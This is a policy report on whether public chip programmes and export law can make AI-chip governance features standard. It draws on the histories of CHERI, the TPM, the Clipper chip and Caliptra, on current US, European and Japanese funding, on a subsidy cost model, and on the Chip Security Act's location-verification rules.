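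CHERI's protection slows software down. Meignan--Masson and colleagues adapted six database systems to CHERI, including MySQL and SQLite, and measured slowdowns of 20% to 60% on Morello. One reason is that capabilities take up twice as much space as ordinary pointers, so fewer fit in the processor's fast cache memory. At the upper end, a company would need about 160 servers to do the work of 100. A commercial processor might do better than Morello, which is a prototype. Arm also offers a faster alternative called memory tagging, which compares small labels on pointers and memory. It slowed a commercial server by only about 10%. Memory tagging catches bad accesses only with some probability, but chips that include it are already on sale.

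The programme had planned for Arm to put CHERI into a standard processor design, and for a major operating system such as Android or Windows to adopt it. By 2025 UKRI no longer considered this likely in the medium term. CHERI would have to compete for chip space with features customers ask for, and someone would have to adapt a huge amount of software. The funded projects typically changed less than 0.1% of the code, but in a system of 10 million lines that could still mean up to 10,000 lines, plus testing. UKRI doubts anyone will do this work unless a major supplier of mobile devices or software demands it.

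CHERI's backers have since concentrated on microcontrollers, the small processors in cars, factory equipment and household devices. In 2022 Microsoft published a version for them, CHERIoT, which it had developed without money from the programme. SCI Semiconductor, a British start-up, had received its first CHERIoT chips from the factory by March 2026, its co-founder announced in CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026). By September the company had raised £5 million and taken more than £2 million in orders, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). Harold's *Codasip bets the company on secure compute* reports that Codasip, which licenses processor designs, is selling its low-end business to concentrate on CHERI.

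CHERI adoption is still at an early stage, 16 years after DARPA began funding the technology. The CHERI Alliance, the trade body that promotes it, reports in *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) that most users are still evaluating it, building prototypes or running early pilots. The Alliance lists the shortage of production chips and limited commercial demand among the main barriers. The British government is adding up to £21 million, including almost £15 million to get CHERI into devices, according to UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*. One recipient, lowRISC, is preparing a CHERI processor for security platforms such as OpenTitan, which is one of the root-of-trust designs recommended for flexHEG. CHERI may therefore help protect governance features even if AI chips themselves never adopt it.

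Public money probably mattered more to CHERI than to most of the features VHSIC funded, since no company had set out to replace the pointer. CHERI therefore does quite well on the test of absence, but it does poorly on the test of general sale. Morello, a CHERI chip, also runs unmodified programs, but they get none of the fine-grained protection until someone adapts and recompiles them.

### The Trusted Platform Module

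A TPM is a small security processor, either a separate chip on a computer's main board or a part of the main processor. As the computer starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and other start-up code. It can then sign those hashes for an outside verifier, much as an AI chip does in attestation. Its most common use is in disk encryption. When Windows encrypts a disk, the TPM releases the key only if the start-up hashes match the expected values, so a thief who removes the disk can't read it.

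Industry designed the TPM. Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft hold the copyright to an early specification, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance's *Trusted Platform Module Protection Profile* (2002). A larger consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, later took over the standard.

The US military was an early customer for TPMs. The Army decided in 2006 that all its computers would need one, and by then it had already bought Dell and Gateway laptops that contained them, according to Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006). In July 2007, the Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) extended the rule to all the Pentagon's new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld computers. If a version with a TPM was available, buyers who chose a computer without one had to justify it in writing. The Pentagon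 was choosing among products that companies already sold, unlike in VHSIC.

Private buyers were asking for TPMs too. In *Enterprise Security*, a guide for businesses, the Trusted Computing Group counted more than 100 million computers with a TPM, including virtually every business model then on sale. It reported that large companies as well as government agencies required TPMs in their tenders. The consortium was promoting its own standard, but TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* also describes TPMs as common in business computers before 2016, and much less common in consumer ones.

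Microsoft closed that gap by requiring manufacturers to build a TPM into every new model of Windows PC and switch it on by default. This rule has applied since 28 July 2016, under Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*, and Microsoft enforced it through its certification programme for Windows hardware. It had already put TPMs in many PCs by the time the better-known requirement came five years later, when Windows 11 made a TPM a condition for upgrading older computers as well.

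Attestation has lagged far behind the chip itself. In 2007 the Pentagon gave device authentication as one of its reasons for buying TPMs. In *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), the US National Security Agency (NSA) found no finished product that could collect signed reports from an organisation's computers, judge them and control network access accordingly. Few hardware and software companies published the hashes of their approved code, so a verifier often had nothing to compare a report with. The NSA's own open-source tool could check reports but not decide on access.

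According to the NSA, Pentagon departments meet the purchasing rule by buying computers with a TPM, whether or not they use it in other ways. The NSA recommended several further uses but didn't require them, because they might make some computers unavailable when a mission needed them. An AI company would have the same worry about a chip that stops working when a check fails.

The owner also has a lot of control over attestation by a TPM. The manufacturer installs a key that identifies the chip, but that key can't sign reports, so the owner's administrators must create a signing key when they set up the computer. A TPM records what the computer is running but can't stop it, which leaves enforcement to other software.

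### The Clipper chip

Clipper was the US government's attempt to spread encryption that it could decrypt. In 1992 AT&T was planning to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls with an ordinary commercial cipher. The government feared that criminals would use the device, so it persuaded AT&T to install a different chip, Clipper, which the White House announced in April 1993.

The NSA designed Clipper's cipher and kept it secret. The government split each chip's unique key into two halves, one held by the standards agency NIST and the other by the Treasury. At the start of a call, the phone sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves, decrypt the block and listen to the call. Clipper protected buyers well against everyone except the government, because a listener without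 both halves had to break the cipher, which used longer keys than the standard commercial cipher of the time.

Officials wanted to make Clipper a standard by buying it. The Justice Department ordered several thousand of AT&T's devices, hoping to lower the price and encourage private customers to follow. In February 1994 the government also made Clipper a voluntary federal standard and eased export rules for products that contained it. CNAS's proposal to give secure AI chips better access to foreign markets is similar to the eased export rules.

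That year *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, by the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze, described a flaw in Clipper's escrow system. The receiving phone used a checksum to confirm that the caller had sent a genuine block, but the checksum was so short that a caller could use trial and error to find a false block that passed. The call would then have Clipper's strong encryption, but the police would have no usable key. The flaw was in the rules around the cipher, so keeping the cipher secret did not prevent it.

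Clipper had already met strong opposition from privacy groups and technology companies. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt, and anyone with a computer could use free encryption software such as PGP, for which the government held no keys. AT&T's device remained the only telephone product with the chip, and the Justice Department was its only significant customer. Clipper was defunct by 1996, although officials later proposed other schemes in which private companies would hold the keys.

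The flaw Blaze found probably didn't cause this failure, because demand was weak before he published it. His discovery is more useful as a technical warning about usage limits. Customers have a strong incentive to defeat a restriction if they can keep the useful part of the product, and they need only one weak check to do it.

### Caliptra, a shared root of trust

Caliptra is the closest of the four to a governance feature because it provides a root of trust, which attestation depends on. It's a block of circuits and firmware that a company can build into its own processor, GPU or storage controller. The CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes the specification, says Caliptra has no measurable effect on a chip's efficiency because it works during start-up and updates, an assurance that CHERI's designers could not give.

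AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. Google and Microsoft run large clouds with chips from many suppliers, each with its own root of trust. In the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich says low-level hardware security needs to be more transparent and consistent. Google's Partha Ranganathan wanted a block that everyone could trust in chips from different makers.

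Anyone may attend meetings, contribute to Caliptra or build it into a chip. Major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote of a committee of the four founders, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). A government that wanted a governance feature in Caliptra would have to persuade at least three of these companies. Even then, others could leave the feature out, since the design has an open licence.

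Caliptra's openness extends to code approval. Microsoft explains that a recent version supports "ownership transfer", which lets the chip check for code its owner has endorsed. This is nearly the opposite of a usage limit because it gives the owner more control, which suits a cloud company that doesn't want to depend entirely on its supplier.

It's less clear how many AI chips contain Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance lists commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server products. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* describes cloud companies as increasingly embedding it. According to the CHIPS Alliance (2026), engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia were due to speak in October 2026 at sessions related to its work on Caliptra and a companion processor project. But a company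 can commit to using Caliptra before it ships any chips that contain it, and can help run the project without using the design in every chip. This matters most for Nvidia, the largest supplier, whose place on the committee doesn't establish that its current GPUs contain Caliptra.

Large customers may make Caliptra standard. After the launch, engineers told SemiAnalysis about the founders' plans, and the firm predicted in *Caliptra* that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in the computing, networking and storage chips they buy. If they do, few suppliers could ignore the requirement from two such large buyers.

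### Why some features spread and others did not

| | CHERI | TPM | Clipper | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it | Researchers, DARPA and the British government | Computer and software companies, then large buyers | US police and intelligence agencies | Cloud and chip companies |
| Who paid | Both governments, Arm and other companies | Manufacturers and their customers | Mostly the US government | Member companies |
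| Who controls the keys | Nobody, since it needs no secret keys | Mostly the owner | Two US agencies | Chipmaker and owner |
| Products | First microcontrollers in 2026 | Nearly all new Windows PCs | One telephone device | Committed for Google, Microsoft and AMD chips; total unclear |
| Switched on | Only for adapted software | Yes, but organisations rarely use remote attestation | Yes, though a caller could defeat the police access | Runs whenever the chip starts |

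Benefit to the buyer explains much of why some features became standard. TPMs protect a company's laptops, and Caliptra's main users helped to design it. Clipper gave its customers something useful, but free software offered encryption without the government's keys. CHERI fits the pattern less well, because it would protect nearly everyone and has still hardly spread. The lost speed and the software work come immediately, while the benefit comes later, as prevented attacks. To spread, a feature probably has to be worth the expense and trouble to the buyer, and require little enough of both to try before everyone else has adopted it.

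Consumer PCs fit this explanation less well. Few people who bought a home computer in 2016 had asked for a TPM, and they got one because Microsoft required it. Ten years of demand from businesses had not brought TPMs to these customers. CHERI lacks a company willing to require it in the same way, and UKRI names this as a main obstacle. Of the five explanations, a dominant company's requirement fits the four cases best, but it is only a partial explanation because the company needs its own reason to require the feature. Microsoft wanted the TPM for security functions in Windows that it could sell to its customers.

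The Pentagon's purchases look much less important. Its 2007 rule covered servers, desktops and laptops, while Microsoft's 2016 rule applied to desktop editions of Windows. If the Pentagon's rule had been decisive, TPMs should have become equally standard in all three. But in 2023, server buyers usually still had to order the TPM as an extra, while most business laptops and desktops already included one, according to the NSA's *Procurement Acceptance Testing Guide*. The NSA attributes this to Microsoft's requirement. The comparison is imperfect because servers have different buyers and often run Linux. Still, it supports the view that military orders helped an existing product spread but didn't make it standard. Clipper also had government orders, but it had almost no other customers and disappeared.

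Openness seems to help, but it isn't enough. Outsiders can read the specifications of CHERI, the TPM and Caliptra, while Clipper's cipher was secret. A cloud company would be unlikely to build a rival's root of trust into its chips if it couldn't inspect the design. But CHERI's designers have published their work for years, and Microsoft gave away the CHERIoT design, and this didn't remove the other obstacles to adoption.

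The last explanation, control of the keys, matters most for usage limits. Clipper is the only one of the four features that gave an outsider a key against the owner's interests, and the only one that failed. This fits the idea that buyers reject such features, but it's a single case, and Clipper also had a secret design and free competitors. Outside control doesn't always put customers off. Millions of people buy phones and games consoles that run only software approved by the manufacturer, because they want the phone or the games. If an AI chip were far better than its rivals, customers might accept a restriction they disliked.

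Four cases are too few to decide between these five explanations. Each explanation can be present or absent in a case, so there are 32 possible combinations (2⁵), and four cases cover at most four of them. The cases also aren't independent, because Microsoft helped create the TPM and Caliptra and developed the version of CHERI now reaching the market. CHERI may still succeed, which would change the comparison. No one can observe what would have happened to the TPM without the Pentagon, or to CHERI without public money.

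For attestation, the fourth premise looks fairly strong. Cloud companies are already building a root of trust for their own reasons, without a government programme, which weakens the case for paying them to do it. The TPM's history suggests that public effort would be more useful on the work needed once the chip exists, such as getting companies to publish the hashes of approved firmware and providing software to evaluate signed reports. Location checks are a harder case because they use the same signed replies but mainly serve an outside party.

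The premise is much weaker for usage limits. None of the four cases shows customers keeping a restriction that worked only against them, and Clipper suggests that government purchases won't make them want one. A requirement from the largest buyers could spread a usage limit as effectively as Windows spread the TPM, but Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would have to demand chips that someone else could turn off.

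## What today's public chip programmes could pay for or require

In late 2024 the United States had a new research consortium that seemed well suited to work on governance features, and CNAS proposed that it run a "grand challenge" to develop secure ones. Eight months later the government cancelled the consortium's funding. The fifth premise is that today's programmes have the money, legal authority and access to the companies that matter. Whether that is true now depends on what has replaced the consortium and on the other programmes in America, Europe and Japan.

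### Plans for a new national consortium

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories and $11 billion for research. The largest research project was the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), which by law had to operate as a public-private consortium. A nonprofit called Natcast ran it. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), Natcast held awards worth $7.4 billion and had registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members. Paying members would have been able to use shared laboratories, apply for funding and join research projects.

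CNAS wanted to divide the work on governance features among several bodies. DARPA would fund the riskiest early research, and the Pentagon's Microelectronics Commons, a network of regional hubs, would build prototypes. The NSTC would then support the features until companies could take them over. A separate CHIPS Act programme on packaging would develop tamper-proof enclosures, and the government's cybersecurity agency would look into paying outsiders to find flaws.

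The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, had made a broader case for security research that April. IFP's *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024) points out that chips increasingly combine pieces of silicon from several companies, so no single developer can see every weakness in the finished product. IFP wanted the NSTC to organise its members to find and fix these weaknesses, and to license the results free of charge to as many members as possible.

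IFP also warned that the NSTC could subsidise research that companies already planned. It recommended a central campus and strong leadership so that the consortium could set its own agenda. This might have worked while public money lasted, but IFP expected the NSTC to rely more on members' fees after five years. A company that disliked a usage limit could then stop paying, much as three companies left Sematech over its change of direction.

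In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple also recommend a publicly backed programme with open results, perhaps modelled on DARPA. They argue that better verification would allow AI chips to be exported more widely, because sellers could keep detailed guarantees about how the chips are used. A DARPA-style programme contracts with whoever can do the work and doesn't need rival companies to agree on an agenda, so their proposal depends much less on the NSTC than CNAS's does.

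### How the consortium ended

In August 2025 the Department of Commerce told Natcast that their agreement was void. It argued that officials in the previous administration had broken the Government Corporation Control Act, which bars the government from setting up an entity to act for an agency unless a law specifically allows it. Natcast laid off all its staff and closed the next month. GAO estimates that the change cost $64.1 million in expenses such as leases, and that at least two years of planning were lost.

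The legal objection concerned the government's role in creating Natcast, so it might not apply to a consortium founded by companies, as Sematech was. But companies would have to trust that the next administration would honour the agreement, because new governance features could take four years or more to design and put into chips, at least as long as a presidential term.

Commerce re-established the NSTC in April 2026 and now manages it directly, but for now it is more like a funding office than a consortium. The new charter lists the private sector, the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation as members. Officials told GAO that, as of May, they had not contacted any of the three agencies about it. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *CHIPS R&D Office reshapes pathways for semiconductor R&D and investment* (2026) that the charter contains no technical goals, governing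 bodies or detailed duties for members.

The packaging programme, which CNAS had in mind for tamper-proof enclosures, has also stalled. It made three awards of $100 million each in January 2025. Commerce terminated one award and halted payments to a second recipient, which stopped work in February 2026. The third recipient has received nothing. Altogether, Commerce has cancelled about $7.8 billion of the $11 billion for research, and by mid-2026 it had spent only $506.8 million.

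### What the research money buys now

Most of the money now goes out through a single call for proposals, NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2026). A project needs a budget of at least $10 million, and officials negotiate a separate agreement for each award. They may ask for shares in the company, licences to its technology or part of its revenue. NIST funds long projects in phases, and later phases depend on good results and continued relevance to its goals.

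These terms would suit a governance feature quite well. NIST could pay a company to build a prototype enclosure, have an independent laboratory attack it, and fund the next phase only if the enclosure withstood the attack. It could also take a licence to the design and offer it to other chipmakers. The call's topics include standards for security and provenance (where a component came from) and measurement methods for checking supply chains. They don't include attestation, location checks or usage limits, although a proposal for one of these might fit under security.

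Officials have mostly funded other subjects. The first three awards under the new approach, worth $900 million according to GAO, went to a light source for printing chips, AI for discovering materials, and chips for harsh environments. The next awards were for quantum computing. Hsiao (2026), in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*, reports awards to five companies in September. Two more followed in November, with up to $100 million for Atom Computing (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*, 2026) and up to $38 million for Diraq (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026). These ten awards total about $1.8 billion. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards to 4 firms* (2026) describes another group, for power semiconductors and the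 materials they need.

Some planned US chip funding is for AI hardware. In July the Department of Commerce (2026) signed letters of intent, which are not yet final awards, with seven companies for a total of $874 million. GlobalFoundries would get the most, up to $300 million, to help it put optical links next to AI processors. Extropic, a start-up, would get up to $75 million for a processor that uses natural thermal fluctuations to compute. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom are not among the seven.

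OBSIDIA Semiconductors, which would receive up to $34 million, or about 4% of the total, has the project closest to a governance feature. It is developing a way to detect counterfeit or malicious components without damaging them. This could help with Ansari's concern that a state might plant a flaw during manufacture, but it wouldn't show an outsider where a working chip is or what its owner is doing with it.

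### Research for the Pentagon

The cancellations did not affect DARPA's main chip programme, Next-Generation Microelectronics Manufacturing, because its money comes from the defence budget. The programme concentrates on packaging, and DARPA wants it to serve both military and commercial users. In 2024 DARPA awarded $840 million to a centre at the University of Texas that will make prototypes. A facility that joins chips in new ways could presumably also build a tamper-resistant package, though that isn't its purpose.

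An earlier DARPA programme came closer to attestation. It paid companies to automate adding security to chip designs, so that engineers could weigh the protection against its effects on power use, chip area and speed. Arm worked on a secure reference design and on a "fully attested" system for managing devices after they leave the factory. Arm was a sensible choice of contractor because many other companies license its processor designs.

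DARPA's newest project in this area, Bordeaux, combines cyber security, AI models and AI hardware. DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026) invited proposals for prototypes by May and anticipated several awards. The project is top secret, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *March briefings set for top-secret program blending cyber security and artificial intelligence* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether it includes governance features. If it does, the secrecy may limit their use in commercial chips. Cloud companies chose an open design for Caliptra partly so that they could inspect it, and foreign buyers would have even more reason to want a design they can inspect.

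The Pentagon also has smaller sources of money. It requested $512.2 million in 2026 funding for a programme to secure its chips and their supply, according to HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics*. The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Hardware (AI HW) Projects* (2025) describes a $6.7 million project led by Stanford to reduce AI hardware's energy use. A project of that size could probably build and test a prototype enclosure, but not prepare one for a commercial AI chip.

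### The government's shares in Intel

Since August 2025 the US government has owned 9.9% of Intel, which designs chips and also makes them for other companies. The Commerce Department received the shares when it amended Intel's factory subsidies. The Government Accountability Office reports that the stake was worth $8.9 billion at the time and about $44.6 billion by July 2026.

The government's large stake in Intel gives it limited influence over whether the company adds a governance feature. Under the terms that Intel announced, the government has no seat on the board and must vote with the directors on most matters. Commerce also gave up its main source of leverage when the amendment removed every construction and production milestone that Intel had not yet reached. Commerce considered all six projects complete because Intel had already spent enough on eligible costs, and it paid out the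 full $7.865 billion.

Owning shares in a company also gives the government a reason not to burden it. If a usage limit made Intel's chips less attractive and reduced its share price by 1%, the government would lose about $446 million on paper, 13 times the proposed award to OBSIDIA. The government's stakes in other companies are much smaller but create the same conflict of interest. Intel also sells too few AI chips to make a feature standard by adopting it alone.

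Other conditions in the factory subsidies have been easy to undo. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Commerce renegotiated agreements with 14 companies. Some of the changes removed requirements to provide employee childcare, and two projects no longer have to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. Commerce could drop a requirement to include a governance feature in the same way, particularly if the company never wanted it.

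### Europe, Britain and Japan

The EU supports its chip industry mainly through the Chips Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, national governments and three industry associations. It aimed to combine nearly €11 billion of public and private money by 2030. According to *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026) by ESIA, the European chip industry's association, the partnership funds joint research on topics that industry proposes and carries out the EU's own programme for chip design and production.

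ESIA wants to keep both roles and to have the EU replace its rigid restrictions on intellectual property and on moving technology within a company. Chip companies are therefore already asking for looser conditions on European research money. Requiring a governance feature would add a condition that they have no commercial reason to accept.

The European Commission proposed a new law, Chips Act 2.0, in June 2026. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) explains that the 2023 act concentrated too much on large factories and too little on design and on demand from industry. European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) says the proposal includes "innovation procurement". This generally means that public bodies commit to buying products still in development, which could create a first market for secure AI chips. But the proposal still needs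 approval from Parliament and the member states, and Science|Business reports that the Commission had not indicated how much money the new act would have.

The EU has also started to support chip designers directly, with €525 million announced in November (Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026)). However, none of the companies that supply most of the world's AI computing power is European. The EU could require a governance feature from the start-ups it funds, but they would then bear a cost that Nvidia doesn't.

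Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2023 with £800 million for risky research across all of science. CNAS suggested it as a partner for developing governance features and finding weaknesses in chips. Ammann and Dalrymple have worked there on an AI safety programme. A separate £42 million programme aims to make AI hardware much cheaper. ARIA gives its programme directors unusual freedom to choose what to fund. One of them could start work on tamper resistance without first persuading any chip company, though the companies could ignore the result.

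Eight large Japanese companies founded the chip manufacturer Rapidus in 2022. By 2025 the Japanese government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to it, and Rapidus planned to begin mass production in 2027. As a foundry, it could, for instance, develop a secure way to put keys into chips in the factory. It would struggle to insist on a usage limit, because a new foundry needs business and is unlikely to turn away customers who don't want one.

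| Programme | Public money | AI chip designers | What the funder can require | Work close to governance features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act research, including the NSTC | $11 billion, mostly unspent | Start-ups; none of the largest among the 2026 awards described here | Terms negotiated for each award, including shares and licences | Detecting counterfeit components |
| DARPA | About $4 billion a year for all subjects | Contractors on particular projects | Whatever the contract specifies | Automated chip security; possibly Bordeaux, which is secret |
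| Stake in Intel | Shares worth $44.6 billion in July 2026 | Intel | Very little | None announced |
| Chips Joint Undertaking | Part of nearly €11 billion by 2030 | European companies | Grant conditions | General security research |
| ARIA | £800 million to start with | Whoever wins a grant or contract | Project goals and terms | Interest from former and current staff |
| Rapidus | About ¥1.7 trillion by 2025 | Customers of the foundry | Conditions on continued support | None announced |

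### Public budgets and the companies' own spending

Nvidia spent about $12.9 billion on research and development in the financial year that ended in January 2025, more than the whole CHIPS Act research fund, which Congress meant to last five years. Its sales have more than tripled since then, and it now expects $428 billion a year, or about $1.2 billion a day. The whole fund equals about nine days of those sales.

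Public research is still worthwhile, because some of the missing work is cheap by the industry's standards. A few tens of millions of dollars could pay several teams to build enclosures and others to break them. But such amounts are far too small to change a large company's plans by themselves. Nvidia would be very unlikely to accept an unwanted condition and give up shares for an award equal to a few hours of sales.

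Public purchases have the same limitation, since governments buy too few AI chips to change what companies sell to everyone else.

The fifth premise is therefore true for research but mostly false for changes to commercial products. The American programme has money left and flexible legal terms, but it lacks a working consortium, and the largest AI chip designers have little reason to apply.

### When a company gains by adding a feature

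A simple calculation shows why a subsidy can pay for a feature's development and still not get it into products. A company that cares only about profit gains by adding the feature if

S + W ≥ F + N·k + m·L

Here S is the subsidy and W is the added revenue the feature brings, net of the cost of earning it. F is the cost of designing the feature, N is the number of chips sold, and k is the added cost per chip. The last term is the profit margin per chip, m, multiplied by L, the number of sales lost because customers distrust the feature.

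Suppose the design costs $50 million and the company sells 5 million chips, each of which costs $5 more to make. The margin is $20,000 per chip. These numbers are only illustrative, and don't describe any particular company. The engineering then costs

F + N·k = $50 million + 5 million × $5 = $75 million

A subsidy of $75 million covers this exactly. But if distrust costs the company 50,000 sales, or 1% of the total, it also loses

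m·L = $20,000 × 50,000 = $1 billion

The subsidy covers none of that. The result depends mostly on L, which is also the number that nobody knows:

| Sales lost (L) | Share of sales | Lost margin | Total cost of the feature | Left after a $75 million subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0 | $75 million | $0 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | $100 million | $175 million | $100 million |
| 50,000 | 1% | $1 billion | $1.075 billion | $1 billion |
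| 250,000 | 5% | $5 billion | $5.075 billion | $5 billion |

Lost sales become the larger cost once they exceed 3,750 chips, or 0.075% of the company's sales. If the company lost 5% of its sales, compensating that one company for one year would take almost half the CHIPS Act research fund.

Delay can have a similar effect, so even a feature that customers trusted completely could be too expensive if it were added late in the design. The company in this example sells about 96,000 chips a week. If the feature delayed a new chip by one week, and a tenth of that week's buyers went to a rival, the company would lose about $190 million.

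The formula also shows when a subsidy would be wasted. If the added revenue already exceeds all the costs, the company will include the feature anyway. The subsidy changes the decision only if

0 < F + N·k + m·L − W ≤ S

A subsidy makes the difference only if the feature would lose money without it, but no more than the subsidy is worth. If the feature adds $50 million in revenue, for example, a $75 million subsidy makes the difference only if the company loses no more than 2,500 sales, or 0.05%. Attestation may well be profitable enough to need no subsidy, while a usage limit could easily cost far more than any research grant. The public would get much for its money only from features between these two extremes.

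The model treats L as fixed, but L partly depends on what other companies do. L would be smaller if all the leading designers adopted the feature together, although an agreement among rivals to sell a less attractive product might raise antitrust questions.

New sales can make up for lost ones. In the example, a feature that opened a market for 53,750 more chips would pay for itself without any subsidy. This is the appeal of CNAS's proposal to tie export access to security features. A government could also promise to buy the chips. At about $37,500 each, the price in the Indian smuggling case, 50,000 chips would cost $1.9 billion, though the government could use them. Only orders that the company wouldn't have received anyway would compensate it.

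### Work that suits public money

Public money works best where it lowers a cost for every company at once, or gives customers a reason to trust the feature. Research on tamper resistance lowers a shared cost and perhaps also builds some trust. CNAS notes that AI developers want better physical security to protect their models from theft, and that the research this requires overlaps heavily with the research governance features need. A company that runs a valuable model in someone else's data centre wants a chip that stays secure even against the people who hold it. Better tamper resistance could therefore increase W, giving it an advantage over VHSIC's radiation hardening.

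Test laboratories could reduce L. Some customers may fear that a governance feature contains a back door or will fail and stop their work, and independent tests could address both concerns. If a laboratory reduced the lost sales in the example by a tenth, from 50,000 to 45,000, it would save the company $100 million, which is probably more than the tests would cost. How much the tests would reassure buyers is uncertain.

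NIST is a good place to test tamper resistance. Its laboratories' work has survived better than the rest of the CHIPS Act research. They started 65 projects on measurement and testing, which had cost about $347 million by December 2025, and Commerce plans to continue the 64 that are unfinished. The projects have already led to 25 proposed or published standards. One is developing three-dimensional images of structures beneath a chip's surface, partly for security. The law also names measurement for security and supply-chain checks as a research area for the NSTC, so testing tamper resistance would need no new authority.

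Reference designs, which companies can copy or adapt, would reduce the design cost F. Suppose four companies would each spend $50 million designing the same protected circuits, for a total of $200 million. If a public programme developed a common design for $60 million, and each company spent $10 million fitting it into its own chip, the total would fall to $100 million. The programme would save this much only if all four companies intended to use the design. Caliptra already provides a common design for the root of trust, so a programme would add more by designing an enclosure or a protected usage meter.

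Programmes can start on these tasks without Nvidia's agreement, although they would need its engineers' help to fit the results into a real AI chip. Usage limits are a much worse use of the money, because laboratory confirmation that a limit works as described won't help with customers who object to having one at all.

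## Export law and Nvidia's sales terms as another route

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software to show where their GPUs are. No consortium had worked on this, and no law yet required it. The sixth premise is that a public chip programme adds something that law and sales terms do not. Location verification is the best test of that premise so far, because lawmakers, officials and the largest chip designer all pushed the same feature within about a year and a half.

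### How large the smuggling problem is

Smuggled AI chips are hard to count because officials learn only about the shipments they catch. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now accepts that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls.

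Individual cases give some idea of the scale. Besides the 2,400 chips that went through Malaysia and the 8,000 that went to Russia, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites a case that the Justice Department announced on 25 March. Prosecutors accuse two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, or about $283,000 per chip. That is more than seven times the price in the Russian case. Perhaps the 600 items were servers, which often hold eight GPUs each. That would mean 4,800 chips at about $35,000 each, which is much closer to the usual price.

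On that reading, the three cases add up to about 15,000 chips. At $37,500 each, they would cost roughly $570 million, or half a day of Nvidia's current sales. The cases are therefore weak evidence of the total amount of smuggling, since a far larger amount could still be a tiny part of the company's business. A mandatory location check would improve the estimate, because officials would learn how many exported chips fail it.

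### What the Chip Security Act would accept

The main bill on location verification is the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 with three other Republicans and four Democrats. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version.

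Huizenga has also tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. There are two main versions for this purpose: a discussion draft from August 2025, Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, and a longer text from June 2026, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Both apply to exported chips and computers for AI data centres, and both define a chip security mechanism more broadly than the name suggests. A company could comply through any of these methods, if Commerce allowed it:

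- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the customer has permission to keep the chips;
- periodic statements from an American company or its subsidiary that all the chips are accounted for, provided Commerce is satisfied that the company keeps them under continuous and secure control;
- delay-based location checks through a trusted landmark server.

The 2025 draft also accepted other methods that Commerce judged could establish a chip's location with significant confidence. Under the 2026 text, Commerce can accept statements from other companies it considers reliable, and a company also has to prove that it controls the repair and disposal of chips.

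The 2026 text calls the company statements "attestations", but an employee signs them, not a chip. CSET found only physical inspections and delay-based checks good enough for its purposes, so these statements would not meet its standard. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power are all American, so they could probably comply for their foreign data centres by submitting such statements. The Act could therefore take full effect without making location verification a standard feature.

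### How the bill changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own text on 26 March 2026, after the first version for the defence bill and before the second. The 2026 version gives Commerce more preparation and discretion than the 2025 draft.

| | August 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Permit location verification | Show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern |
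| Preparation | None specified | Report to Congress within 210 days, proposed rules within 270 |
| Main requirement | Within one year | Within one year, as far as it is consistent with Commerce's report |
| Reports of trouble | Exporters with a licence must report credible evidence of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism can't rule out diversion |
| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require any that its study identifies | Commerce may require them |
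| Notice to Congress before a waiver | 7 days | 30 days |

If the president signed the 2026 text on December 31, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September, and issue the final rule by the end of the year.

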